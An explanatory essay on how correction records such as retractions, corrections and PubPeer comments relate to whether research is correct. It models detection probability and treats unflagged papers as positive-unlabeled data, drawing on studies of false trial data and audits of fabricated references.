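# What the absence of a discovered error says about whether research is correct

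## Corrections, retractions and what an unflagged paper is

When a published paper turns out to be wrong, a journal can retract it or print a correction, its authors can withdraw it, or a reader can post a criticism online. Most papers never receive any of these. That is weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems, because a public notice appears only if someone finds the error, reports it and gets it recorded. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely it was that a given kind of error in a given paper would go through all three steps.

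### The kinds of record

Retraction is the most serious formal notice. According to the magazine Science Editor, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, treats it as a way to correct the literature and warn readers about publications with flawed data. A retracted paper usually stays online, marked as retracted. A correction amends part of a paper without withdrawing it. COPE's guidelines, as summarised in STAT's *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't* (2023), advise a correction when only a small part of the paper is invalid and a retraction when the flaws might affect its findings and conclusions.

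Editors also use the terms "erratum" and "corrigendum", but they define them differently. Scholastica, which sells journal software, uses "erratum" for errors that editors or typesetters introduce and "corrigendum" for the authors' own. PKP, another maker of publishing software, uses "erratum" for any published change that affects an article's metadata or meaning, and calls errata the most common form of correction. Journals also don't draw a firm line between correcting and retracting in practice. The sociologist Cohen (2025), in *Corrections and Retractions NAS remarks*, listed the handful of notices in leading sociology journals since 2000. The American Sociological Review issued corrections for two coding errors that the authors found themselves, although the results changed and only some of the hypotheses were still supported. The Journal of Health and Social Behavior retracted a paper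 over a coding error that other people found, and published a corrected version under the same title.

An expression of concern is an editor's public warning that a paper may have a problem. According to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*, editors sometimes use it when they are seriously worried about a paper's reliability but have too little information to retract it before an institution finishes investigating. Author withdrawal, in which authors withdraw their own paper, is most familiar from preprint servers such as arXiv. Authors there can mark a manuscript as withdrawn, often with a line giving the reason, while earlier versions stay readable. Some journals use "withdrawal" for what others call a retraction, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (Grieneisen and Zhang, 2012) counted the two together. PubPeer is a website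 where people can comment on published papers, anonymously if they like. No journal editor rules on the comments, which range from questions to full demonstrations of a mistake.

All of these are correction records. A paper is flagged if at least one of them identifies a problem in it, and unflagged if none does. These labels don't indicate whether the paper is correct.

### How many papers carry a flag

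The blog Retraction Watch created the main public list of retractions, the Retraction Watch Database. Taylor's *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers* reported that it held more than 18,000 papers and conference materials, going back to the 1970s, when it was released in October 2018. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) put the total at over 55,000 retractions in February 2025, by which time the database belonged to Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly articles. By late August 2026 Retraction Watch gave the total as over 66,000. The database also holds some other notices. Jamieson's *Improving the Correction and Retraction Process and Communication about It* (2025) counted 38,991 retractions, expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements in it for the ten years to June 2025.

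Journals retracted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, and the retracted share of articles has stayed below 0.22% every year. UA.News, in *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*, attributes both figures to a report that the US National Academies published in November 2026. Retractions peaked in 2023 at more than 10,000, double the figure for 2020. Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, trace much of that peak to one publisher, Hindawi, which retracted more than 8,000 articles.

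The share of papers retracted depends on which database is used to count the total. Zimmer and Bousquet give 2.8 million new articles a year in Web of Science and Scopus, and 6 million in Dimensions, which covers more languages and disciplines. Five thousand retractions are about 0.18% of the first number and 0.08% of the second. Rates over longer periods are lower, and *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier studies that found 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers. Rates vary far more between publishers. Oppenlaender (2026) found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320.02 at Hindawi. At ACM, the computing society, 98.3% of the 354 retractions were related to a single incident. A yearly total can therefore jump because one publisher retracted many papers at once, even if scientists made errors no more often than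 before.

Retractions are also only part of the record, and a paper flagged in one place can appear to have no problems in another. Zimmer and Bousquet cite a 2023 analysis of more than 17,000 publications reported on PubPeer, of which only 21.5% were later corrected.

### What counts as an error

An error rate can't be interpreted without knowing which errors count. One of the least serious kinds is a typo that appears in a printed formula but not in the authors' code. The National Academies found similarly minor mistakes when they held back their own report on corrections and retractions for five days. Their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that some citations had authors' first names wrong, although the cited works existed and supported the text.

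Mistakes in analysis are more serious. In The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), critics of two papers on plantations say that one misread satellite data, mistaking the temporary dip when growers replant oil palm for a loss of productive area. They say the other, a 2023 paper in Nature, overstated the deforestation due to rubber because of sampling errors. A correction to the rubber paper appeared after almost two years and 98 citations. The journal that published the oil palm paper declined to retract it, and the critics' rebuttal was still under review nearly a year later. This is one side's account, and the dispute is unresolved. But even if the critics are right, a reader checking the oil palm paper during those months would have found no formal notice of an error.

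Fabricated data are the extreme case. Zimmer and Bousquet distinguish misconduct from error, which they regard as inherent in the scientific method. Intent doesn't affect whether a result is correct, since an honest coding mistake and an invented dataset can leave the same false number in a table. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* similarly recommends that editors judge whether a paper is reliable separately from the institution's inquiry into intent and blame.

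Retraction counts combine all of this and also include cases with no scientific error. Grieneisen and Zhang collected 4,449 publications retracted between 1928 and 2011 and sorted the stated reasons into 15 categories. Publishing misconduct, such as plagiarism or printing the same work twice, was a reason in 47% of cases, questionable data or interpretations in 42%, and research misconduct in 20%. Some notices gave several reasons, and about 18% gave none. Grieneisen and Zhang concluded that most retracted articles do not contain flawed data, though they took the notices at face value.

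A base error rate is the share of papers, or of single claims, with an error of a stated kind, so accurate rates can differ widely when one counts a narrow kind of error and another a broad one. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used an automated tool to check 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing for references to works that do not exist. It found them in 619 papers, or 0.12%, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that an earlier audit by the same group found such references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million medical papers, or 0.11%. On his blog, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs puts the unreliable share of the unretracted literature at anything from 40% to over 80%. These figures don't conflict,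 because a paper can be unreliable even if all its references are genuine. But Brembs's range is hard to use because he does not say there what makes a work unreliable.

### Shown correct, checked, never checked

An unflagged paper can be in at least three different conditions, and nothing in a list of retractions separates them.

For some papers, somebody has shown that a specified part is correct. A proof assistant, which is software that checks every logical step, has accepted the theorem, or an outsider has rerun the code on the original data and got the published table. For others, somebody has looked for errors and found none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. In Topaz's audits, a paper passed if the tool could match its references to real works, so passing doesn't show whether those works support the text. The medical audit also left out the 23%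 of references that lacked the identifier it relied on. Nobody has checked the remaining papers since they passed peer review.

Some papers remain unflagged even though someone has found an error in them. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, later president of Stanford, told the journal Science about problems with images in two of his 2001 papers. The editors agreed to errata in 2016 but, STAT reports, never posted them. The journal carried no notice of the problems for about six years before it published expressions of concern.

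A checker's precision is the share of its reports that are real errors, and its recall is the share of real errors that it reports. Two experts examined 400 of the references that Topaz's tool had flagged in the 500,000 papers and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated, which is an estimate of the tool's precision. Its recall remains unknown, because the experts looked only at references it had flagged. We need the recall to judge what an unflagged paper means, because a checker that never raises a false alarm may still miss nearly every error.

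### How much silence is worth

Treat all the readers, authors, editors and websites that could expose an error as one large checker. Its recall is the detection probability, *d*: the chance that a paper which does contain an error of the stated kind gets flagged by a given date. Write *p* for the base error rate, and suppose for the moment that there are no false flags, so that every flagged paper really has such an error. A share *pd* of all papers then has an error and a flag, a share *p*(1 − *d*) has an error and no flag, and 1 − *pd* is the share with no flag. Hence

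P(error, given no flag) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers contain an error, so *p* is 20%. If *d* is 5%, ten of the 200 get flagged. The other 190 are among the 990 unflagged papers, so an unflagged paper has a 19.2% chance of containing an error, barely below the original 20%. If *d* is 90%, only 20 papers with errors remain among 820 unflagged ones, and the chance drops to 2.4%.

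| Base error rate | *d* = 5% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

The value of *d* is an average over checked and unchecked papers. Suppose that people check 100 of the 1,000 papers, chosen without regard to quality, and that they catch and record half of the errors in those. Overall *d* is then 5%. An unflagged paper from the checked hundred has an 11.1% chance of an error, while one from the other 900 still has a 20% chance. If a reader cannot tell which group an unflagged paper came from, the chance is 19.2%. Knowing that somebody seriously checked an unflagged paper is therefore much more informative than knowing only that it has no flag.

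Actual retraction rates suggest that the lack of a retraction may be only weak evidence that a paper is correct. If there are no false flags, the share of papers retracted equals *pd*, where *p* is the share with an error that deserves retraction and *d* is the share of those that journals retract. If 20% of papers had such an error and journals retracted 0.22% of all papers, *d* would be about 1%, and an unretracted paper would still have a 19.8% chance of such an error. The retraction rate would also be 0.22% if 1% of papers had such errors and journals caught 22% of them, so the rate alone cannot determine *p* or *d*.

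A low chance of error can also come entirely from a low base rate. At the time of the audit, journals had retracted two of the 619 papers with fabricated references, or about 0.3%, so the absence of a retraction was practically no evidence that a paper's references were real. An unretracted paper from the audited sample still very probably had no fabricated reference, because so few papers did. The papers were also recent. They dated from January 2023 to March 2026, and a retraction comes on average almost 2.4 years after publication. Detection probability also varies between papers, so using a single *d* for the whole literature is a simplification.

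In 1995, the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used a well-known maxim, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," as the title of a short note in the British Medical Journal about clinical trials. When a trial finds no significant difference between two treatments, readers take it to have shown that there is none, although a small trial can easily miss a difference that matters.

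The Bayesian reply, which the philosopher Elliott Sober has worked through, starts from how probable the silence is if the paper has an error and if it doesn't. If there are no false flags, a paper without an error is certain to stay unflagged, while one with an error stays unflagged with probability 1 − *d*. Silence therefore lowers the odds of an error by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*), which is 1.05 when *d* is 5% and 10 when *d* is 90%. In the example above, the odds start at 1 to 4 and fall to about 1 to 4.2 in the first case and 1 to 40 in the second.

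Taken literally, the maxim is false whenever *d* is above zero, because the absence of a flag then shifts the odds slightly towards correctness. Altman and Bland are still right to warn against moving from "nobody found it" to "it isn't there", since a factor of 1.05 is far too small to justify that conclusion. The absence of a flag tells us nothing only when *d* = 0. Sober discusses Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose wide-meshed net would bring up no small fish however many the lake held. Similarly, a tool that looks only for fabricated references would flag no coding errors however many a paper contained.

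## How an error gets from a paper into the public record

Six things must happen before a formal notice of an error reaches readers. Someone competent must examine the work, the error must be visible in the material they have, and they must notice it and report it. The journal must then act on the report, and the databases that readers consult must record what the journal did.

### Why small losses add up

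The detection probability *d* is the product of the chances of passing each step:

*d* = P(examined) × P(visible) × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(journal acts) × P(databases record it)

Each factor is the chance of passing a step among the errors that have passed all the steps before it. Take 1,000 papers that contain an error, with invented chances:

| Step | Chance of passing | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
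| Someone competent examines the paper | 50% | 500 |
| The error is visible to that person | 50% | 250 |
| The person notices it | 50% | 125 |
| The person reports it | 40% | 50 |
| The journal acts | 20% | 10 |
| Databases record the act | 90% | 9 |

Here *d* is 0.9%, although half the papers had a competent examiner. It would rise to 4.5% if journals acted on every report, or to 3.6% if instead every paper had an examiner who never missed a visible error. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so people outside the research team won't find an error they can't see, however many of them read the paper.

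The result also depends on which correction records you count. If all 50 people in the example had posted their reports on PubPeer, 50 papers would have a flag and 9 would have a formal notice.

Researchers have measured some of these losses, but in different fields and for different kinds of error, so multiplying their figures would not give *d* for any real group of papers.

### Who looks

Peer review is the only check that nearly every journal article gets, and editors struggle to find reviewers. Zimmer and Bousquet, who have both edited a pharmacology journal, write that journals often contact 30 or 40 people to find two.

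Published papers get very uneven attention. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, sorted 17,244 papers by their comments on PubPeer. Life science journals made up 11% of the journals in their comparison but published 57% of the papers with alleged errors or misconduct. The social sciences and humanities had 30% of the journals and 3% of those papers. Biologists may make more errors, or more people may be looking for errors in biology, and the counts alone don't show which. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* raises the same doubt about retractions, whose concentration in some fields and countries might mean that nobody is checking the others properly.

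### What the examiner can see

The best evidence on how visible errors are comes from an editor who checked some trials with the raw data and others without. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. For the other 373, he had the manuscript and whatever else he could find, such as the trial's registered protocol and the authors' earlier papers. He counted data as false if he found material copied from other publications, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values or wrong calculations.

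He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it after publication. He classed 40 of the trials with spreadsheets (26%) and 3 of those without (1%) as zombies.

The two groups differed from the start, because Carlisle at first asked for spreadsheets only when a trial made him suspicious. That would push up the 44%. But in early 2019 the journal began asking for them routinely from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, which allows a fairer comparison of all submissions before and after the change. He found false data in 12 of 314 submissions (4%) before it and 61 of 212 (29%) after. The rate also rose within single countries, so a shift in where the trials came from can't easily explain the jump. Among trials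 from India, for example, it went from 1 of 27 to 7 of 17.

The raw comparison suggests that someone with only the manuscript finds about one in twenty of the cases that a spreadsheet would expose, and the comparison between periods suggests about one in seven. Either way, most of the false data were invisible in the text that a journal would have printed. A statistical test that needs only the printed averages for each group of patients did little better. It checks whether the groups are more or less alike than random allocation should make them, and it missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data at Carlisle's threshold of 0.01.

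One man made these judgments knowing who the authors were, and he concedes that he was harder on authors who had sent him a zombie before. "False" also does not always mean fraudulent, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the editors took to be minor, unintentional errors. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of how common fraud is in medical trials, but the gap between 2% and 44% is too wide to be mostly due to differences in strictness.

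Most readers of a published trial, like the editor without a spreadsheet, cannot check the individual patient data. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024), a later study of submissions to the same journal, found that identifying a problematic trial often depends on these data, which are often unavailable after publication. The problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but the study found no other reliable way to tell them from the rest.

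### Which errors surface

People tend to discover an error if the evidence against it is in the paper or elsewhere in public, but not if that evidence is only on the authors' computers.

| Error | What would expose it | Who has that |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated image | The matching picture | Any reader |
| Copied text | The earlier publication | Any reader with search software |
| Sums that do not add up | The printed numbers | Any reader who recalculates |
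| False step in a proof | The printed argument | A specialist who reads it closely |
| Bug in unshared code | The code | The authors |
| Invented raw data | Odd patterns in the full dataset, if there are any | The authors and anyone they send it to |
| Undisclosed choice of analysis | A record of the analyses that the authors tried | The authors |
| Omitted result | A study plan registered in advance, or the authors' files | Readers if there is a plan, otherwise the authors |

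The three zombie trials that Carlisle identified without a spreadsheet all had errors from the top half of the table. One manuscript reported 32 proportions of patients, all with even numerators. Another gave 23 p-values, 21 of them wrong. The third had copied data and graphs from a published paper.

A bug in code can produce a wrong table that is as tidy and consistent as the right one. If the authors share the code, outsiders can find the bug by re-running it. Otherwise, a correction depends on the authors or another insider reporting the error. Authors themselves found the two coding errors that the American Sociological Review corrected. According to Carlisle, the reasons for retracting early COVID-19 trials included colleagues' reports that authors had lied.

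Omissions and undisclosed choices can leave evidence. Bramley found evidence of a risk of outcome reporting bias, where authors leave out unwanted results, and of p-hacking, where they try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Such evidence may show that a group of trials has a problem without showing which trials are wrong, but a journal can only correct a particular paper.

The mix of complaints on PubPeer fits this division. In the sample that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós sorted, 64% of the papers had comments about manipulated images or data, 7% about flawed methods and 2% about honest errors. These figures don't show that manipulation is nine times as common as bad method, because a stranger can demonstrate a duplicated image by putting two pictures side by side, whereas a flawed analysis takes longer to establish and is easier to dispute.

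A search exposes an invented reference, but someone has to read a real work to find out that it doesn't support the text citing it. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the research-integrity scholar Mohammad Hosseini calls invented references "low-hanging fruit". He thinks that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem, and that nobody can detect them well yet.

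### Seeing an error without noticing it

Carlisle missed problems even when he had the data. The spreadsheet for one trial contained repeated sequences of numbers that he did not notice until the authors' fourth revision, after the journal had provisionally accepted the paper. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Three other trials by one set of authors had some patients in common, with changed ages, heights or weights. He discovered this only when he compared the spreadsheets while writing his own paper.

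Thorough checking is also slow. One trial went through five revisions and was published before the journal asked for its data. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle noticed the copied segments when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on the file. Ordinary readers have little reason to spend that long on a paper that looks fine.

### Errors that people know about and don't report

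In mathematics the evidence is usually on the page, in a proof that any specialist can follow. Mistakes often go uncorrected there too, according to *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* by Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara. He writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that many mistakes known to experts are never written down, so the correction "lives in the folklore of the community".

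One of his examples is a paper that he and a former student published in the journal Semigroup Forum in 2023. In 2026 he asked an AI model to check it, and the model found that the proof of one theorem misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, although the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same problem some months before. His post about the mistake mentions no correction in the journal.

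Castillo-Ramirez had used AI to check a few dozen papers. It reported mistakes in five of them, and he checked these himself and found that all five were real. In some cases, a theorem as stated had a counterexample. He does not know how many mistakes the AI missed, and one mathematician's selection of papers can't give an error rate for the subject. No one has counted the mistakes that circulate only by word of mouth. His account does show that an expert can notice an error without the journal's readers being told.

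Medical editors have a different reason for keeping quiet, which is their duty of confidentiality to authors. When Anaesthesia rejected a trial, the authors could submit it elsewhere, and this duty made it hard to warn other journals. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials in which he had identified false data were later published, including 15 that he had classed as zombies. Three of the 24 appeared in Anaesthesia, including the two whose authors had corrected minor errors. For most of the others, someone competent had found the problem before publication, and the journal that published the trial may never have known.

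### What journals do with a report

A report on PubPeer often leads to no formal notice from the journal. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found notices for 21.5% of the 14,290 papers in their sample with alleged errors or misconduct. The whole sample of 17,244 also included papers that drew praise or ordinary scientific criticism, and 18.6% of it had a notice. Zimmer and Bousquet incorrectly give "more than 17,000" as the base for the 21.5% figure.

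Whether a paper received a notice depended more on the journal than on the type of complaint. Journals issued notices for 29% of the papers with alleged plagiarism, fake peer review and similar publishing fraud, and for around 20% of those with alleged manipulation, flawed methods or honest errors. The Journal of Biological Chemistry had acted on 38% of its papers that drew complaints, and Oncotarget on 13%.

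The 21.5% could be too low or too high as an estimate of how often journals act on a real error. Journals are slow to act, with errata coming about 300 days after the PubPeer comment and retractions about 540 days after. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós extend the trend from older papers to estimate that journals would eventually act on about 34% of the problem papers published in 2019. PubPeer also does not check whether complaints are true, so some are unfounded. A journal does nothing wrong by ignoring those, so the share of real errors that journals act on may be higher.

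Journals respond much better to official findings. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite two earlier studies of papers in which an investigation had established misconduct. Journals had published notices for 83% of the papers in one study and 73% in the other, which still leaves 17% and 27% without one. Editors seem reluctant to decide a dispute themselves and more willing to act once an institution has decided it.

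### Fabricated references

Topaz's audit of medical papers found invented references in 2,810 of them, which shows that every step between a paper and the public record can fail for one kind of error. His group's system checked 97.1 million references in open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and used AI to distinguish invented references from real ones that had, for example, an abbreviated title. Retraction Watch reports that the share of papers with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

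Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, which employs one of Topaz's co-authors. They had acted on the other 45 or so, but *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that none of the retractions was for the fake references and none of the corrections dealt with them. The audit therefore found no notice about this error on any of the 2,810 papers. If the tool was right about nearly all of them, *d* for fabricated references was probably no higher than about 0.1% by early 2026.

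The 1.6% and the 21.5% from PubPeer describe papers found in different ways, so it would be unfair to conclude from the gap that publishers care less about references. The PubPeer papers had all drawn a public complaint. The audit found its papers by searching for the error, and in most cases the editors had probably never heard of the problem. A journal had looked into each of the roughly 45 papers with notices, and the invented references were still there afterwards, so even a flagged paper may contain an error that nobody has recorded.

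Whether journals act on the papers the audit identified will depend partly on what response editors think an invented reference warrants. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argue for retracting any paper that contains one. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, as they might be in a paper where 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. He thinks a correction is more proportionate when a paper has one or two invented references that are incidental. Since 91% of the papers have only one or two, a list of retractions would miss most of these errors even if every journal followed his advice.

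### From the journal to the databases

Fewer errors are lost at the last step. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós compared three sources and found notices for 3,445 of the papers in their initial, larger sample. PubPeer's pages showed notices for 89.3% of those papers, so a reader who relied on PubPeer alone would have missed the notices for about one in ten. Zimmer and Bousquet write that publishers also pass notices on to databases such as Web of Science and Scopus, but that the databases are not always updated immediately.

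### Does heavy use expose errors?

Many scientists would accept all this for obscure papers but still trust a result that thousands of people have used. A simple argument supports them. If each of *n* users independently has a chance *q* of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Even if *q* is only 5%, the chance with fifty users is 92%.

Close attention seems to have shortened the wait for retractions early in the pandemic. Few papers have ever had as many anxious readers as those on COVID-19 in 2020, and Carlisle notes that Retraction Watch listed 30 retracted COVID-19 trials by the end of that July. Some of these were retracted for reasons other than error, such as ethical violations or duplicate publication. Two other COVID-19 papers were retracted within an hour of each other because all but one of their authors could not get access to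 the patient data, which a company called Surgisphere held.

The boiling points of chemicals are a counter-example. Chemists look them up constantly, and one widely used reference database goes back more than 75 years. *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, a report by the news agency Qazinform, describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, trained an AI model to predict boiling points and found that its predictions kept differing from the database's values. He first assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the errors were in the database. He also found that later works had carried inaccurate measurements from century-old studies into modern reference books.

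The report does not name the database or date each error, so we can't conclude that chemists used any particular wrong value for 75 years. But the century-old measurements had clearly stayed in the record through a great deal of use. *Graph Convolutional Neural Network Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point* (Qu, Kearsley and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a model also picked out errors in its training data.

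Both assumptions behind the argument from many users fail here. Somebody who looks up a boiling point and uses it in a calculation is not testing it, and the calculation may work well enough even if the value is a few degrees off. For such a user *q* is close to zero, and if it is exactly zero, the formula gives zero for any number of users. The users were also not independent. When one handbook copies a value from another, the two agree, and a chemist who consults both will take the agreement for confirmation. Pios got further because he had a prediction independent of the disputed entry and then read the sources.

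Heavy use exposes an error when the error makes the users' own work fail, or when the attention leads somebody to ask for the underlying data. Use is therefore different from scrutiny, which is checking that could have exposed an error had there been one. Many people read PREDIMED, a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet, but it was a statistical screen of its baseline data that led the New England Journal of Medicine to investigate and retract it.

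## Correction records as positive-unlabeled data

A retraction database lists papers that somebody found to be wrong, but nobody keeps a matching list of papers that are right. Medical records similarly list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but usually not the ones that the patient doesn't have, so someone without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may just not have gone to a doctor. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) uses medical records as an example of positive-unlabeled data, in which some positives are labeled and everything else is a mixture of positives and negatives. Computer scientists have studied such data since the early 2000s, and their results also apply to papers with errors.

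### Two unknowns for every observation

Let *y* = 1 if a paper has an error of the stated kind and *y* = 0 otherwise, and let *s* = 1 if the paper is flagged by a given date and *s* = 0 otherwise. Let *x* stand for the paper's observed features, such as its field, journal, year, citation count or full text. Anyone can look up *x* and *s*, but not *y*. Suppose for now that there are no false flags, so a paper with *s* = 1 always has *y* = 1.

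The detection probability can differ from paper to paper, so write it as *e*(*x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*), the chance that a paper with features *x* gets flagged if it has an error. Among all papers with features *x*, the share with a flag is then

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*)

The average of *e*(*x*) over all papers with errors is *d* in the earlier formulas. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the label frequency and write it as *c*.

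Correction records give the left-hand side of this equation, but we want the last factor on the right. As with the overall retraction rate, the records don't show how the product splits. Here are two invented groups of papers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers with an error | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Detection probability | 10% | 1% |
| Flagged papers | 10 (0.1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
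| Errors among unflagged papers | 90 | 990 |
| Chance that an unflagged paper has an error | 0.9% | 9.9% |

The two groups have identical records, although an unflagged paper in group B is eleven times as likely to be wrong. A bigger database wouldn't help, because ten million papers would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% but would still fit any error rate and detection rate that multiply to it. For example, 0.1% of papers could have errors and people catch all of them, or every paper could have an error and people catch one in a thousand. Recording more features doesn't help by itself either, because each new combination of features adds one observed share and two unknown rates. Statisticians say that the base error rate is not identifiable from such data.

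### If every error had the same chance of a flag

The simplest solution is to assume that *e*(*x*) is the same number *c* for every paper, which is called the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption. It implies that an error in a famous physics paper is as likely to be flagged as one in an obscure sociology paper, and that flagged papers are a random sample of all papers with errors.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how much follows from it. Because only papers with errors get flags,

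P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = P(*y* = 1 and *s* = 1 | *x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*) × P(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*)

Under SCAR the last factor is *c*, and dividing by it gives

P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *x*) / *c*

To use this, a researcher trains an ordinary classifier to predict which papers have flags, treating every unflagged paper as correct. If the classifier is accurate, its output *g*(*x*) is close to P(*s* = 1 | *x*), the chance of a flag, and dividing it by *c* gives the chance of an error. If *c* is 5% and papers of some type have a 1% chance of a flag, 20% of them have an error. The chance that an unflagged paper has an error is ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *g*(*x*)/(1 − *g*(*x*)), which is 19.2% here, as in the earlier table for a base rate of 20% and a detection probability of 5%.

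If SCAR holds, someone who only wants to know which papers to check first can rank them by *g*(*x*) without knowing *c*, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order.

To estimate *c*, Elkan and Noto hold some of the data back from training, run the classifier on the flagged cases in the held-back part, and average its outputs. This works because a flagged paper certainly has an error, so P(*y* = 1 | *x*) is 1 and *g*(*x*) should equal *c*. They tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 negatives and 500 positives, and labeled a fifth of the positives. Using 20 held-back cases, they estimated *c* at 0.193, compared with a true value of 0.2.

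That reasoning needs an assumption beyond SCAR. A flagged paper has an error, but *g*(*x*) depends only on the paper's features, and other papers with the same features may not have one. The estimate is right only if the features separate papers with errors from the rest, so that every paper that looks like a flagged one also has an error. Otherwise *g*(*x*) is on average below *c* for flagged papers, so the estimate of *c* is too low and the estimated base error rate is too high.

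As an extreme case, suppose that 20% of papers have an error, *c* is 5%, and the only recorded feature is the day of the week on which the paper appeared. The day doesn't help predict flags, so the classifier gives every paper the average chance of a flag, which is 5% of 20%, or 1%. The estimate of *c* is then also 1%. Dividing the 1% of papers with flags by this estimate gives a base error rate of 100% instead of 20%.

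A paper's field, journal and citation count are more informative than the day of the week, but they don't come close to separating papers with errors from the rest. The full text is enough, in principle, to identify some errors, such as a false step in a printed proof, but it often isn't enough to identify invented patient data, as Carlisle found with trials for which he had no spreadsheets.

Elkan and Noto wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. They could check their method on real data because someone had examined the 4,906 unlabeled records by hand and found that 348, or 7%, belonged in the database. Background knowledge had suggested perhaps 10%. Correction records don't allow the same check unless someone examines the unflagged papers.

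### What happens when famous papers get more flags

SCAR is a poor description of how errors in papers surface, because the chance of a flag depends heavily on the kind of error and on the journal. The damage goes beyond imprecise estimates, as another invented example shows. People here watch famous journals closely and mostly ignore obscure ones:

| | Famous journals | Obscure journals |
|---|---|---|
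| Papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers with an error | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Detection probability | 20% | 1% |
| Flagged papers | 100 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| SCAR estimate of papers with an error | 2,083 (20.8%) | 417 (4.2%) |

The SCAR estimates use the correct average detection probability of 4.8% (120 flags for 2,500 errors), and they add up to the correct total of 2,500. But they almost exactly swap the two error rates, so someone who used them to decide which journals to check would choose the wrong ones. Changing *c* would raise or lower both estimates together, so their order would still be wrong.

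Researchers can test whether SCAR holds, but not from the records alone. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compare the features of the labeled cases with those of all positives. Since nobody knows which unlabeled cases are positive, they take the base rate as given and estimate the set of positives by adding the unlabeled cases that most resemble the labeled ones. They then repeatedly assign artificial labels at random within that set to see how large a difference chance would produce. In their experiments, the test detected various departures from SCAR.

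In the example above, with journal type as the only feature, this procedure would put all 2,380 hidden errors in famous journals, because papers there are more likely to be flagged. The test would probably still reject SCAR, since obscure journals have 17% of the flagged papers and would have only 1% of the supposed errors. But the result would suggest that people check obscure journals too closely, when the opposite is true. So the test can suggest that SCAR is false, but it can't reliably show which papers people have neglected.

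Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) proposed a weaker assumption, "selected at random" (SAR), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. It allows *e*(*x*) to vary, but only with the observed features. The example satisfies SAR if an error's chance of being flagged depends only on whether the journal is famous. SAR is more realistic than SCAR, but on its own it again leaves two unknowns for each observed share.

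### What would identify the base error rate

The missing information has to come from outside the flags. It can be a group of papers that are nearly all bad, a known detection probability, or an audited sample of papers.

If nearly every paper in some region of *x* has an error, then the share of flagged papers in that region is the detection probability there. Under SCAR, the detection probability is the same everywhere else. Bekker and Davis call the existence of such a region the positive subdomain assumption. It is weaker than the separability that Elkan and Noto's average requires, because it allows papers with and without errors to look alike outside the region.

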